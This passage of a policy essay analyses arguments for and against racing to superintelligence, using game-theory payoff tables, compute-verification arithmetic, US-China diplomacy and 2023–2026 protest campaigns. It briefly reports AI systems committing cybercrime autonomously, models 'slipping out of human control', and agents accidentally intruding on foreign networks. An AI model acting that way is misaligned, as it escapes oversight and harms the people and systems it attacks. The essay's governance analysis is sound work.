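The determinist argument also depends on foreseeing where technology is going. *Making AI Inevitable* (Mark Fisher and John Severini, 2025) examines how people make such forecasts and concludes that they rest more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. It divides the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to transform society, and sceptics, with a strong and a weak form of each. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain and weak ones think it likely, while strong sceptics think nobody can make useful long-range forecasts.

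People usually forecast technological progress by drawing a curve through the past and extending it. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production, which kept doubling, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that each technology levels off but argues that a steeper one always replaces it, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fits curves that flatten out. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Fisher and Severini argue that no one can tell which kind of curve they are looking at while it is still rising.

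Bostrom relied on surveys of experts in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but many of the experts had probably already absorbed the idea that progress is accelerating, and people who think the subject is important are more likely to answer. Forecasts from such surveys look like independent evidence, but they partly repeat the assumption of accelerating progress.

Much of this holds up, though events have supported the transformationalists more than Fisher and Severini did. Borretti points out that in five years AI went from systems that could barely put a sentence together to ones that commit cybercrime on their own. Long-run uncertainty also matters less to a forecast for the next two or three years, which can draw on what existing systems do. It is still a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain about the whole course of technology.

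Fisher and Severini, like O'Sullivan, warn that such certainty can be self-fulfilling, mainly because companies and governments that think AGI is bound to come have a strong reason to get it first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

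Mechanize's essay closes by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this undermines its claim of inevitability, because people who truly thought an outcome was certain wouldn't need to recruit for it. That isn't quite fair to Barnett and colleagues, who say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. They also concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible even when giving it up is not. They object to delaying AI because they want its benefits, including cures that could greatly lengthen people's lives, as soon as possible.

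## The argument that someone else will build it

Barnett and colleagues defend building AI partly by arguing that others will do it anyway, and many people in the industry agree. Pavan Kushwaha, who founded the cybersecurity company Kratikal, said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*, "If one player pauses research, another actor will continue." He added that this could make the world even less safe. The argument depends on a prediction about how rival companies and governments would respond to restraint, not on a law of history, and people can examine that prediction.

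### What the argument assumes

The argument is that if one company stops developing superintelligence, its rivals will continue, and if one country stops all its companies, another country will build it. On this view, restraint changes only who builds it first.

The first step assumes that rivals can replace whatever the company would have done, and often they can. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about a fifth of the computing power of the five largest developers, by Epoch AI's estimates. But it rents almost all of its chips, so if it stopped training models, the cloud companies could rent the same chips to OpenAI. Stopping matters more when a company is in the lead. If it is four months ahead, nobody will have a better model than its last one for about four months, and its rivals lose an example to copy. Those rivals might also speed up to take its customers, or slow down because it was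 the company they were trying to beat.

The second step assumes that another country is trying to build superintelligence, is close enough to succeed, and would gain something lasting by being first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls this lasting gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the whole world. If being first didn't bring that advantage, coming second would be expensive and perhaps dangerous, but the loser could catch up.

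The conclusion depends on two more assumptions: that timing and care make no difference, and that anyone who holds back must do so alone. But researchers could use extra years to work on safety, and the first two steps don't apply to companies that obey the same law or countries that keep the same treaty.

People can make this argument and still believe that choices matter. Someone who insists that America must win, for example, thinks it matters enormously who builds superintelligence. The argument is a reason not to slow down alone, so a person who accepts all of it can still campaign for a treaty.

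### A game for two countries

Game theory can show when the argument works. Suppose two countries each choose whether to pace AI development or to race. The table gives invented payoffs for one country, with higher numbers better. The other country faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country paces | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival paces. On average the country gets

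pacing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Pacing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p is above two-thirds. A country should therefore pace if it trusts its rival to do the same, and race otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both countries would prefer to pace together, but either may race out of fear that the other will.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pacing however likely the rival is to pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by pacing. Trust doesn't help, because even a country that is certain its rival will pace gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing.

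Much of the dispute about racing is over which of these tables is right, and that depends partly on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose that a country that races alone gets 6 if it keeps control of what it builds and nothing if it loses control. If the chance of losing control is 10%, racing alone is worth 5.4 on average, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 50%, racing alone is worth 3, and they are in a stag hunt. The switch from one game to the other happens at a chance of one-third. Two governments that disagree only about the danger could therefore also disagree about whether to race.

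The danger also lowers the payoff when both countries race. If a hurried race would probably kill everyone, a country would be worse off racing its rival than letting the rival go ahead alone. In the first table, pacing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does if the payoff for a mutual race is below 0.

Companies need more trust in each rival because they have more rivals. Suppose that a company faces four others, that the payoffs in the first table apply, and that a single racer spoils the result for everyone else. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of pacing, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, slightly below the two-thirds that the company needs. The company would therefore race even though it is fairly confident in each rival. A national law binding all five companies would remove the problem without an international agreement.

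### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country acts against its own interests by racing, even if it wins. They start from a table they attribute to people who favour racing, then revise it in three stages. The last column below follows from their numbers, which they intend only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage | Both pace | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone | When pacing is better |
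|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never, though it ties if the rival is certain to pace |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | When the rival is more than one-third likely to pace |

A mutual race to build superintelligence has a lower payoff because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Better engineering can prevent only some of these. A company might learn to make AI do exactly what the company's owners want, and the owners might then use it to seize power. A country that expected to lose might start a war before its rival finished. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and missiles that are now hard to find. Preventing these outcomes takes laws and negotiations, which can't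 go much faster just because the technology does.

A race would also make safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a test is of little use if competition keeps everyone from acting on the result. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each model, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. This partly answers the common reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, since they also need time to study them.

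The payoff for racing alone falls because being first may not bring a decisive advantage. A large lead might bring one, but the next small improvement probably won't, and large leads are hard to keep. A rival can catch up by stealing the finished model. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would reliably keep out a determined foreign state. But if the winner's advantage is doubtful, losing is also less bad, so the payoff for pacing alone should rise above 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum keep it at 0, which makes their table a little less favourable to pacing than their own reasoning supports.

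Only the last revision to the payoffs makes pacing better than racing. It raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can reduce the dangers together and may become less likely to fight. Before that, racing is always at least as good as pacing, although the paper describes it as no longer the dominant strategy at the third stage. The argument is a good account of how dangerous a race is, but it gives no reason to stay out of one to readers who doubt that the United States and China can cooperate.

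They also question whether there is a race. Writing in July 2025, they noted that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were free to download. They cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed it racing to AGI. If that was right, American leaders who announced a race could have started one by convincing Chinese leaders that China had to win it.

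This part of the case is the most dated. American spending on AI is now enormous, though mostly private, and the president talks openly about winning. China's aims are less clear. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, China's AI industry passed 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and was expected to grow by more than 30% in 2026. But a country can sell a great deal of AI without trying to be first to superintelligence, and China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power since 2022.

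### Landemore and Tang's citizens' assembly

By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, but the race continued. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in Noema that month, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, explain why. They describe a race between companies inside a race between their governments. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win, so the international race is "the inner one's best excuse".

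They believe both races are stag hunts. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. In their version, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Since nobody prefers the hare, they reason, the hunters can cooperate without a ruler to force them, as long as they can see one another.

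This is an attractive account of the companies, whose leaders had just said that they would slow down if others did. But that is easy to say, and a leader who secretly hoped to win alone would say it too. Landemore and Tang mostly assume that governments would gain less by racing alone than by slowing down together. Anybody who thinks that the winner takes everything will reject that assumption, and better information about the other governments won't change their mind.

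To reassure rivals, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness every side trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who are brought in by the companies and use the companies' own definitions of danger. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly. These assemblies usually consist of a few dozen to a few hundred people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts, debate and make recommendations.

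A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described how a global assembly might work. The plan starts with a consultation through chatbots, because OpenAI, Google and Meta each reach around a billion people. Within months it could produce a short statement of what people want AI to do and never do. People would then debate the statement online, with AI helping to run the discussions. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies, and perhaps referendums, and send the results to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier texts. The United Nations would be the natural organiser.

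Some of this has precedents. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in a week. Meta held online discussions among almost 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022. But the discussions were about bullying in virtual reality, and Meta had much less at stake than it would in a discussion of whether to stop training its best model.

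The companies would also control the first stage of a process meant to restrain them. Landemore admits that chatbots aren't neutral, citing a comparison by The Economist in which the values of 25 advanced models were often more extreme than those of average people in 88 countries. OpenAI, Google and Meta also don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the consultation would leave out most people in the country that Americans are most worried about, unless Chinese companies ran a version of it and outsiders trusted the result.

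The global assembly's conclusions wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares them with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners have cited against governments for decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to shared safety research or favourable chip supplies. That could influence Britain or Brazil, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

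*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens' assemblies are very good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which takes slow, careful discussion. Diagnosing an urgent technical incident is a different job. An assembly could decide that a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high, but it couldn't tell whether a data centre in Inner Mongolia was training a forbidden model. That would take inspectors whom the other side believed.

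Relying on assemblies is also open to a more general objection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy, including Landemore's, for concentrating on random selection and deliberation. It recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. A panel that disbands after a few weekends has no members to mobilise when a government ignores it. France's climate convention, which Landemore cites as a model, had 150 members who worked for months, and the government then weakened or dropped many of their proposals. An assembly on AI would probably need the support of a movement, and its verdict could give that movement a specific demand.

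### What slowing down could cost

People who favour racing are right that slowing down has drawbacks. One is the risk that a dictatorship gets superintelligence first and uses it to control everybody, with no elections and no prospect of revolt. Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". A permanent tyranny might be almost as bad as extinction, so even a modest chance of it is a strong reason to stay ahead.

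How much a country can slow down alone without losing its lead depends on how big the lead is. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and works at half speed for a year. It makes six months' progress while China makes twelve, so its lead shrinks to two months. After two years at half speed, it would be four months behind. The fear of a Chinese victory therefore limits how much the United States can slow down alone, but does not rule out slowing down. The lead might also shrink more slowly than this, because followers make some of their progress by copying the leader. But nobody knows exactly how big the lead is, and one successful theft could end it.

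Delay also has a price in medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, which is only a guess, each year of delay would cost 20 million lives. This is a heavy cost, and the people who bear it are already ill or soon will be. The gain from delay would be a smaller chance of catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by a quarter of a percentage point also saves 20 million lives on average:

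8,000,000,000 × 0.0025 = 20,000,000

Tang (2026) reports in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. On that estimate, a year's delay would be worth the lives lost to it if it reduced the risk by a fortieth, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would reach the opposite conclusion, because the entire risk is smaller than that. The calculation also assumes that people use the extra year to make AI safer, since a delay in which companies merely waited would lose just as many lives without saving any.

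Slowing the most advanced systems doesn't have to slow all of AI, so it would delay fewer medical advances. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records a Japanese television interview in which Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang argued that tools people know to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that the computing power that would go into systems beyond anyone's understanding should go to safe uses instead. But the safest uses may not be the most valuable. If curing Alzheimer's disease takes a general system that does its own research, a slowdown would postpone the cure.

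A pause could also end badly. If companies stop training but keep buying chips and improving their methods, they could make a very large jump when they start again. If, during a two-year pause, AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the resources available for training would grow by

(3.3 × 3)² ≈ 98 times.

They would grow just as much without the pause, but companies would release several models along the way, and people could notice problems in the weaker ones first. After a pause, the first new model might be far more capable than any that safety researchers had studied. Several companies could also be equally ready to restart, which would make the race closer.

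This is a good objection to a badly designed pause. A better pause would limit purchases of chips as well as training, or let companies resume in small steps, with a ceiling that rises each year. The trends would probably weaken anyway, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, and investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could train a larger model with them. The stockpile would still grow, though more slowly, because chips that serve customers would still earn money.

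### Chips, data centres and what inspectors can detect

An agreement is more attractive if each side can catch the other cheating. Take the table in which racing alone is worth 5, so that a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that an agreement lasts ten months and that each month brings the payoffs in the table. A country that keeps its word throughout gets 4 × 10 = 40. If it cheats from the start and its rival notices after k months and begins to race as well, it gets

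5k + 2(10 − k) = 20 + 3k

A country gains from cheating only if it goes undetected for seven months or more. Inspectors who need three months to find a secret project would therefore be good enough to give countries a reason to keep to an agreed pace, even though each would like to win alone. This holds only if the rival can catch up after it notices the cheating. If AI systems were improving themselves so fast that a three-month lead was decisive, inspectors would have to find cheating almost at once. Agreements are therefore easier to keep before recursive self-improvement has gone very far.

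Training still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. Governments could count chips as they leave the factory and record where they go. A site with 100,000 H100-class chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is about as much as 110,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, and the electricity company knows how much power it uses.

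Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. The same machines can serve customers and train a model. Conventional training is somewhat easier to detect, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly. But companies now do a lot of training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, and most of that work is generating answers, just as when customers use the model. Inspectors can therefore check a limit on the number of chips at a site more easily than a rule like the AI Futures Project's, under which 70% of computing power must serve customers. They would need access to the company's software and records to check that kind of rule, and a company or an army won't willingly show those to a foreign rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the research problem as finding methods that reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible.

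Better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. How long a limit lasts depends on the gap between what it allows and what superintelligence would require:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement in methods)

Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would need, but suppose it needs 100 times as much as today's largest training run, and an agreement allows only a hundredth of what that run used. Better methods would then have to make up a 10,000-fold gap. If methods become three times as efficient each year, that takes a little over eight years. If the agreement also restricts research and slows the improvement to twofold a year, it takes about thirteen. If AI researchers speed it up to tenfold, it takes four. So a limit on computing power can delay superintelligence by a useful amount of time, but it can't prevent it for good without limits on research, which is very hard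 for inspectors to observe.

Developers may also be able to spread training over many small sites. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers around the world to improve another company's model, which had 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The result was far behind the best models. Long distances slow the exchange of data, so dispersed training is still a poor way to build the most capable model. As the methods improve, though, inspectors will have to track individual chips instead of looking for big buildings.

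Countries outside the agreement could also be a problem. Rajesh Chhabra of the technology company Acronis told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that rules which leave countries out create "shadow systems and workarounds". A state that had no say in a limit might willingly host data centres that the limit pushed out of other countries. It would still need chips, so this is mainly a danger if smuggling is easy or China makes enough chips of its own.

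Inspectors can only report cheating, so someone must also penalize it. In the second table, a penalty worth more than 1 brings the payoff for racing alone below 4 and turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions but concede that few concrete proposals are strong enough. Tang's model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Companies did little about the gases that damage the ozone layer until the treaty set a date for ending their use, and then investors made managers switch. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. But manufacturers could profit from selling a replacement for the old refrigerants, and it isn't clear what a frontier company would sell in place of superintelligence.

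*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), whose authors include Wang, now at Meta, describes a harsher approach. It predicts that rival states will deter each other by threatening to wreck any project that comes close to superintelligence, first with sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. This doesn't require trust, but each side must know what the other is building and believe that the other would attack, and a mistake about either could start a war. If data centres became well protected against hackers, only the missiles would be left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might delay superintelligence but are unsure whether anyone should make them.

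### Where Washington and Beijing stand

American policy has mostly treated racing as the best choice. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The government's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. Companies have also used this argument against rules that have little to do with superintelligence. OpenAI, for example, argued that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt America in its contest with China.

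In September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump rejected such calls. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*), though he also said the country could "put guardrails" on the technology. If he meant the first remark literally, he puts a very high value on racing even if nobody else does, and no reassurance about China would persuade him to slow down.

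President Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, at a summit the same month, where the subjects included a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline would be useful if, say, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, because the Chinese government might otherwise take it for an attack. It would not restrict what either country could build. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that by 2 October the president had turned down joint work on AI safety, despite the progress at the summit.

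At home he chose a voluntary accord, which the leaders of six large technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), it is "morally binding". The accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can punish anyone. It may make the companies safer, but it can't reassure Beijing, which has no reason to believe an American board's opinion of its own company. Two weeks earlier, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, had argued in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that voluntary commitments were a start but that safety would require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

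The United States and China have also been building separate groups of partners. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met executives of frontier AI companies at Évian in France in the summer of 2026. All 193 members of the United Nations were invited to a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva soon afterwards. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes these meetings. In July Xi opened an AI conference in Shanghai, where China and 28 other countries founded an international body of their own. More meetings give diplomats more chances to talk, but a limit on superintelligence would need only a few countries to sign, as long as the United States and China were among them.

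China's official language on the danger has become stronger. In 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, ran an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that a runaway increase in AI's intelligence might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger words about the subject.

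A leadership that believed this would see less value in winning alone, since the winner could lose control too. That would make its situation more like a stag hunt than American advocates of racing suppose. But an essay is not a commitment, and China, which has far fewer chips, would benefit from persuading Americans to slow down unilaterally. The United States could find out more by proposing mutual inspections of large data centres, and would lose very little if China refused.

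## Public campaigns and lawsuits, 2023 to 2026

Governments are more likely to propose limits or inspections if many of their citizens ask for them. Since 2023, campaigners have tried letters, hunger strikes, marches and lawsuits. These can draw attention, change what officials or companies say, or change what companies build. Only the last of these effects delays superintelligence directly, and it is the hardest to trace to a campaign because companies seldom say that protesters influenced their decisions.

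### The 2023 pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and every key developer had to join. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if this didn't happen quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The letter also called for regulators who specialise in AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for harm. A few days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter didn't ask anyone to withdraw existing products or stop AI research in general.

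The letter has 31,810 signatures. Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and Russell signed early, and so did three researchers from DeepMind, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The letter quoted this and added, "That point is now."

No company announced a pause. Google released a new model in May and said it was already training a successor, Gemini. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that month. But Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so OpenAI spent part of the six months doing roughly what the letter asked, though for its own reasons. Altman also complained that the letter lacked technical detail.

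The letter had a clearer effect on what officials said. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law cited the letter when they called for a world summit on AI, and said they shared some of its concerns but not its more alarmist statements. The letter's contribution to the summit Britain held that November is less clear, because the British government also wanted to make the country a centre for AI regulation. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs, which resembles the tracking the signers wanted, though OpenAI's founders had proposed something similar. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

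In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not commit them to any action, which probably made it easier to sign than a request to stop work for six months.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

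The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. This goes much further than the pause letter, which asked for six months, because the prohibition could last forever if either condition remains unmet.

The signers had unusually varied backgrounds. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Britain's Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The Future of Life Institute also counted eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures soon after its launch and now lists 134,015, more than four times as many as the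 2023 letter.

Signing takes about a minute, so a large total shows that many people agree, but it is little evidence of what they would give up to get their way. The range of signatories is more useful to politicians than the total, because a Republican can point to Bannon and a Democrat to Susan Rice, who advised President Obama on national security. A few months later, lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The Statement may have made that easier, but the timing and the similar demand don't show that it led to the bill.

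The Statement had no visible effect on what companies built in the following year. It doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition or how, so a chief executive could ignore it without refusing any particular request.

### Hunger strikes and marches

The hunger strikers of September 2025 made narrower demands. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and asked the company to stop racing. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did the same. Trazzi stopped for medical reasons after about a week, and Sheremet stopped after 16 days.

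This was a clever request because the promise would have bound Google only if its rivals also stopped. In a stag hunt, a conditional promise like this makes the other players willing to cooperate. Hassabis didn't make it during the strike. But when an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Hassabis publicly agreed that September with Amodei's proposals for an industry-wide slowdown.

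The strikers therefore got a statement close to the one they had asked for, several months late, but there is no evidence that they caused it. Hassabis has long favoured international cooperation on AI, interviewers had been asking about pauses since 2023, and his September remark was a response to Amodei. The strikers can more plausibly claim that they helped make the question familiar.

Protests in 2026 drew small crowds. On 11 July hundreds of people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) shows a banner at the march reading "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE". About two dozen people protested outside a technology conference in the city on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October a new group called Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders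 and national labour unions, held walkouts across 50 American cities and campuses. *‘Freeze AI Now’* (KQED, 2026) reports that about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI.

Protests in London drew more people. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that around 1,000 people attended a rally by the campaign group PauseAI on 21 November, though Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* gives only "hundreds". Hundreds more marched on 5 December with Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull The Plug.

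The marchers also wanted different things. PauseAI wanted a moratorium on advanced AI. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asked for regulation and democratic oversight, and complained about copyright, surveillance and the environment. French campaigners called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to ask Trump and Xi for an AI treaty at their meeting the following week (announced in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*). A broad coalition can draw more marchers, but a minister could respond to it with a law on data-centre water use that does nothing about superintelligence.

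These marches got news coverage, but no official or company is known to have changed a position because of one. If AP-NORC's poll is right, roughly 170 million American adults think AI is developing too fast, and hardly any of them have marched.

### When small protests work

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that hardly any government had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. This is the best-known number in research on protest, and in the United States it would mean about 12 million people. But it comes from attempts to overthrow governments or win independence, many of which succeeded with fewer people, and Chenoweth has warned against treating it as a law. In the same research on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

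Changing a policy can take far fewer people. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Popular movements draw bigger crowds, so comparing large and small rallies would not separate the effect of a rally from the movement's local popularity. The researchers therefore compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home regardless of local political views, so later differences were probably due to turnout. In the dry places, the local movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester brought the Republicans considerably more than one extra vote.

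The Tea Party drew several hundred thousand people to its rallies, and the Republican Party wanted their votes. Campaigns to slow AI draw smaller crowds, and few Americans think either party would handle AI better than the other. If each of the two dozen protesters outside OpenAI brought in, say, ten votes, the total of 240 would still decide very few elections.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972, shows how a minority can influence a much larger and partly hostile public. The Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near non-violent protests. These protests also changed newspaper coverage and what members of Congress talked about, particularly when police or mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, attention moved to crime and order. Using rainfall again, Wasow estimates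 that violent protests in 1968 shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

Disruption short of violence can also backfire. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protesters who used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. Extreme tactics attract the most coverage, but they lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five, because readers felt they had less in common with the protesters.

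But a movement's moderates may gain from its radicals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found, in a study of 2,772 people, that a radical faction raised support for a moderate one in the same movement. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% between surveys taken before and after the disruption. The rise was small, and because the surveys had no comparison group, something else in the news could have caused it.

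A hunger strike is extreme, but it harms the striker rather than commuters, so it may avoid some of the resentment. But it puts less pressure on a company than on a prison, which is responsible for keeping its inmates alive. Threats are much more likely to do damage. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat it linked to someone formerly involved with Stop AI, a protest group that says it is non-violent. An incident like that lets a company talk about its employees' safety instead of its models.

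Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007) studied protests against American corporations from 1962 to 1990. Protests moved share prices more when they got a lot of coverage and concerned workers or customers. They moved prices less when the press had already covered the company heavily, presumably because investors learned little new. Journalists write about OpenAI and Anthropic every day, so investors probably learn almost nothing from a picket outside either company's offices.

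A campaign's chances depend on what it targets as well as on its tactics. The sociologist William Gamson examined 53 American protest groups from before 1945 and found that those that wanted to displace their opponents seldom won. Asking a frontier company to abandon superintelligence is close to trying to displace it, unlike asking it to accept outside inspectors. Small groups also do better when decision-makers are already closely divided, as the campaign against sonic booms did when Congress was tiring of the cost of a supersonic airliner.

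### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, aimed at that company alone. It says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers specifically accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping in February 2026 its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

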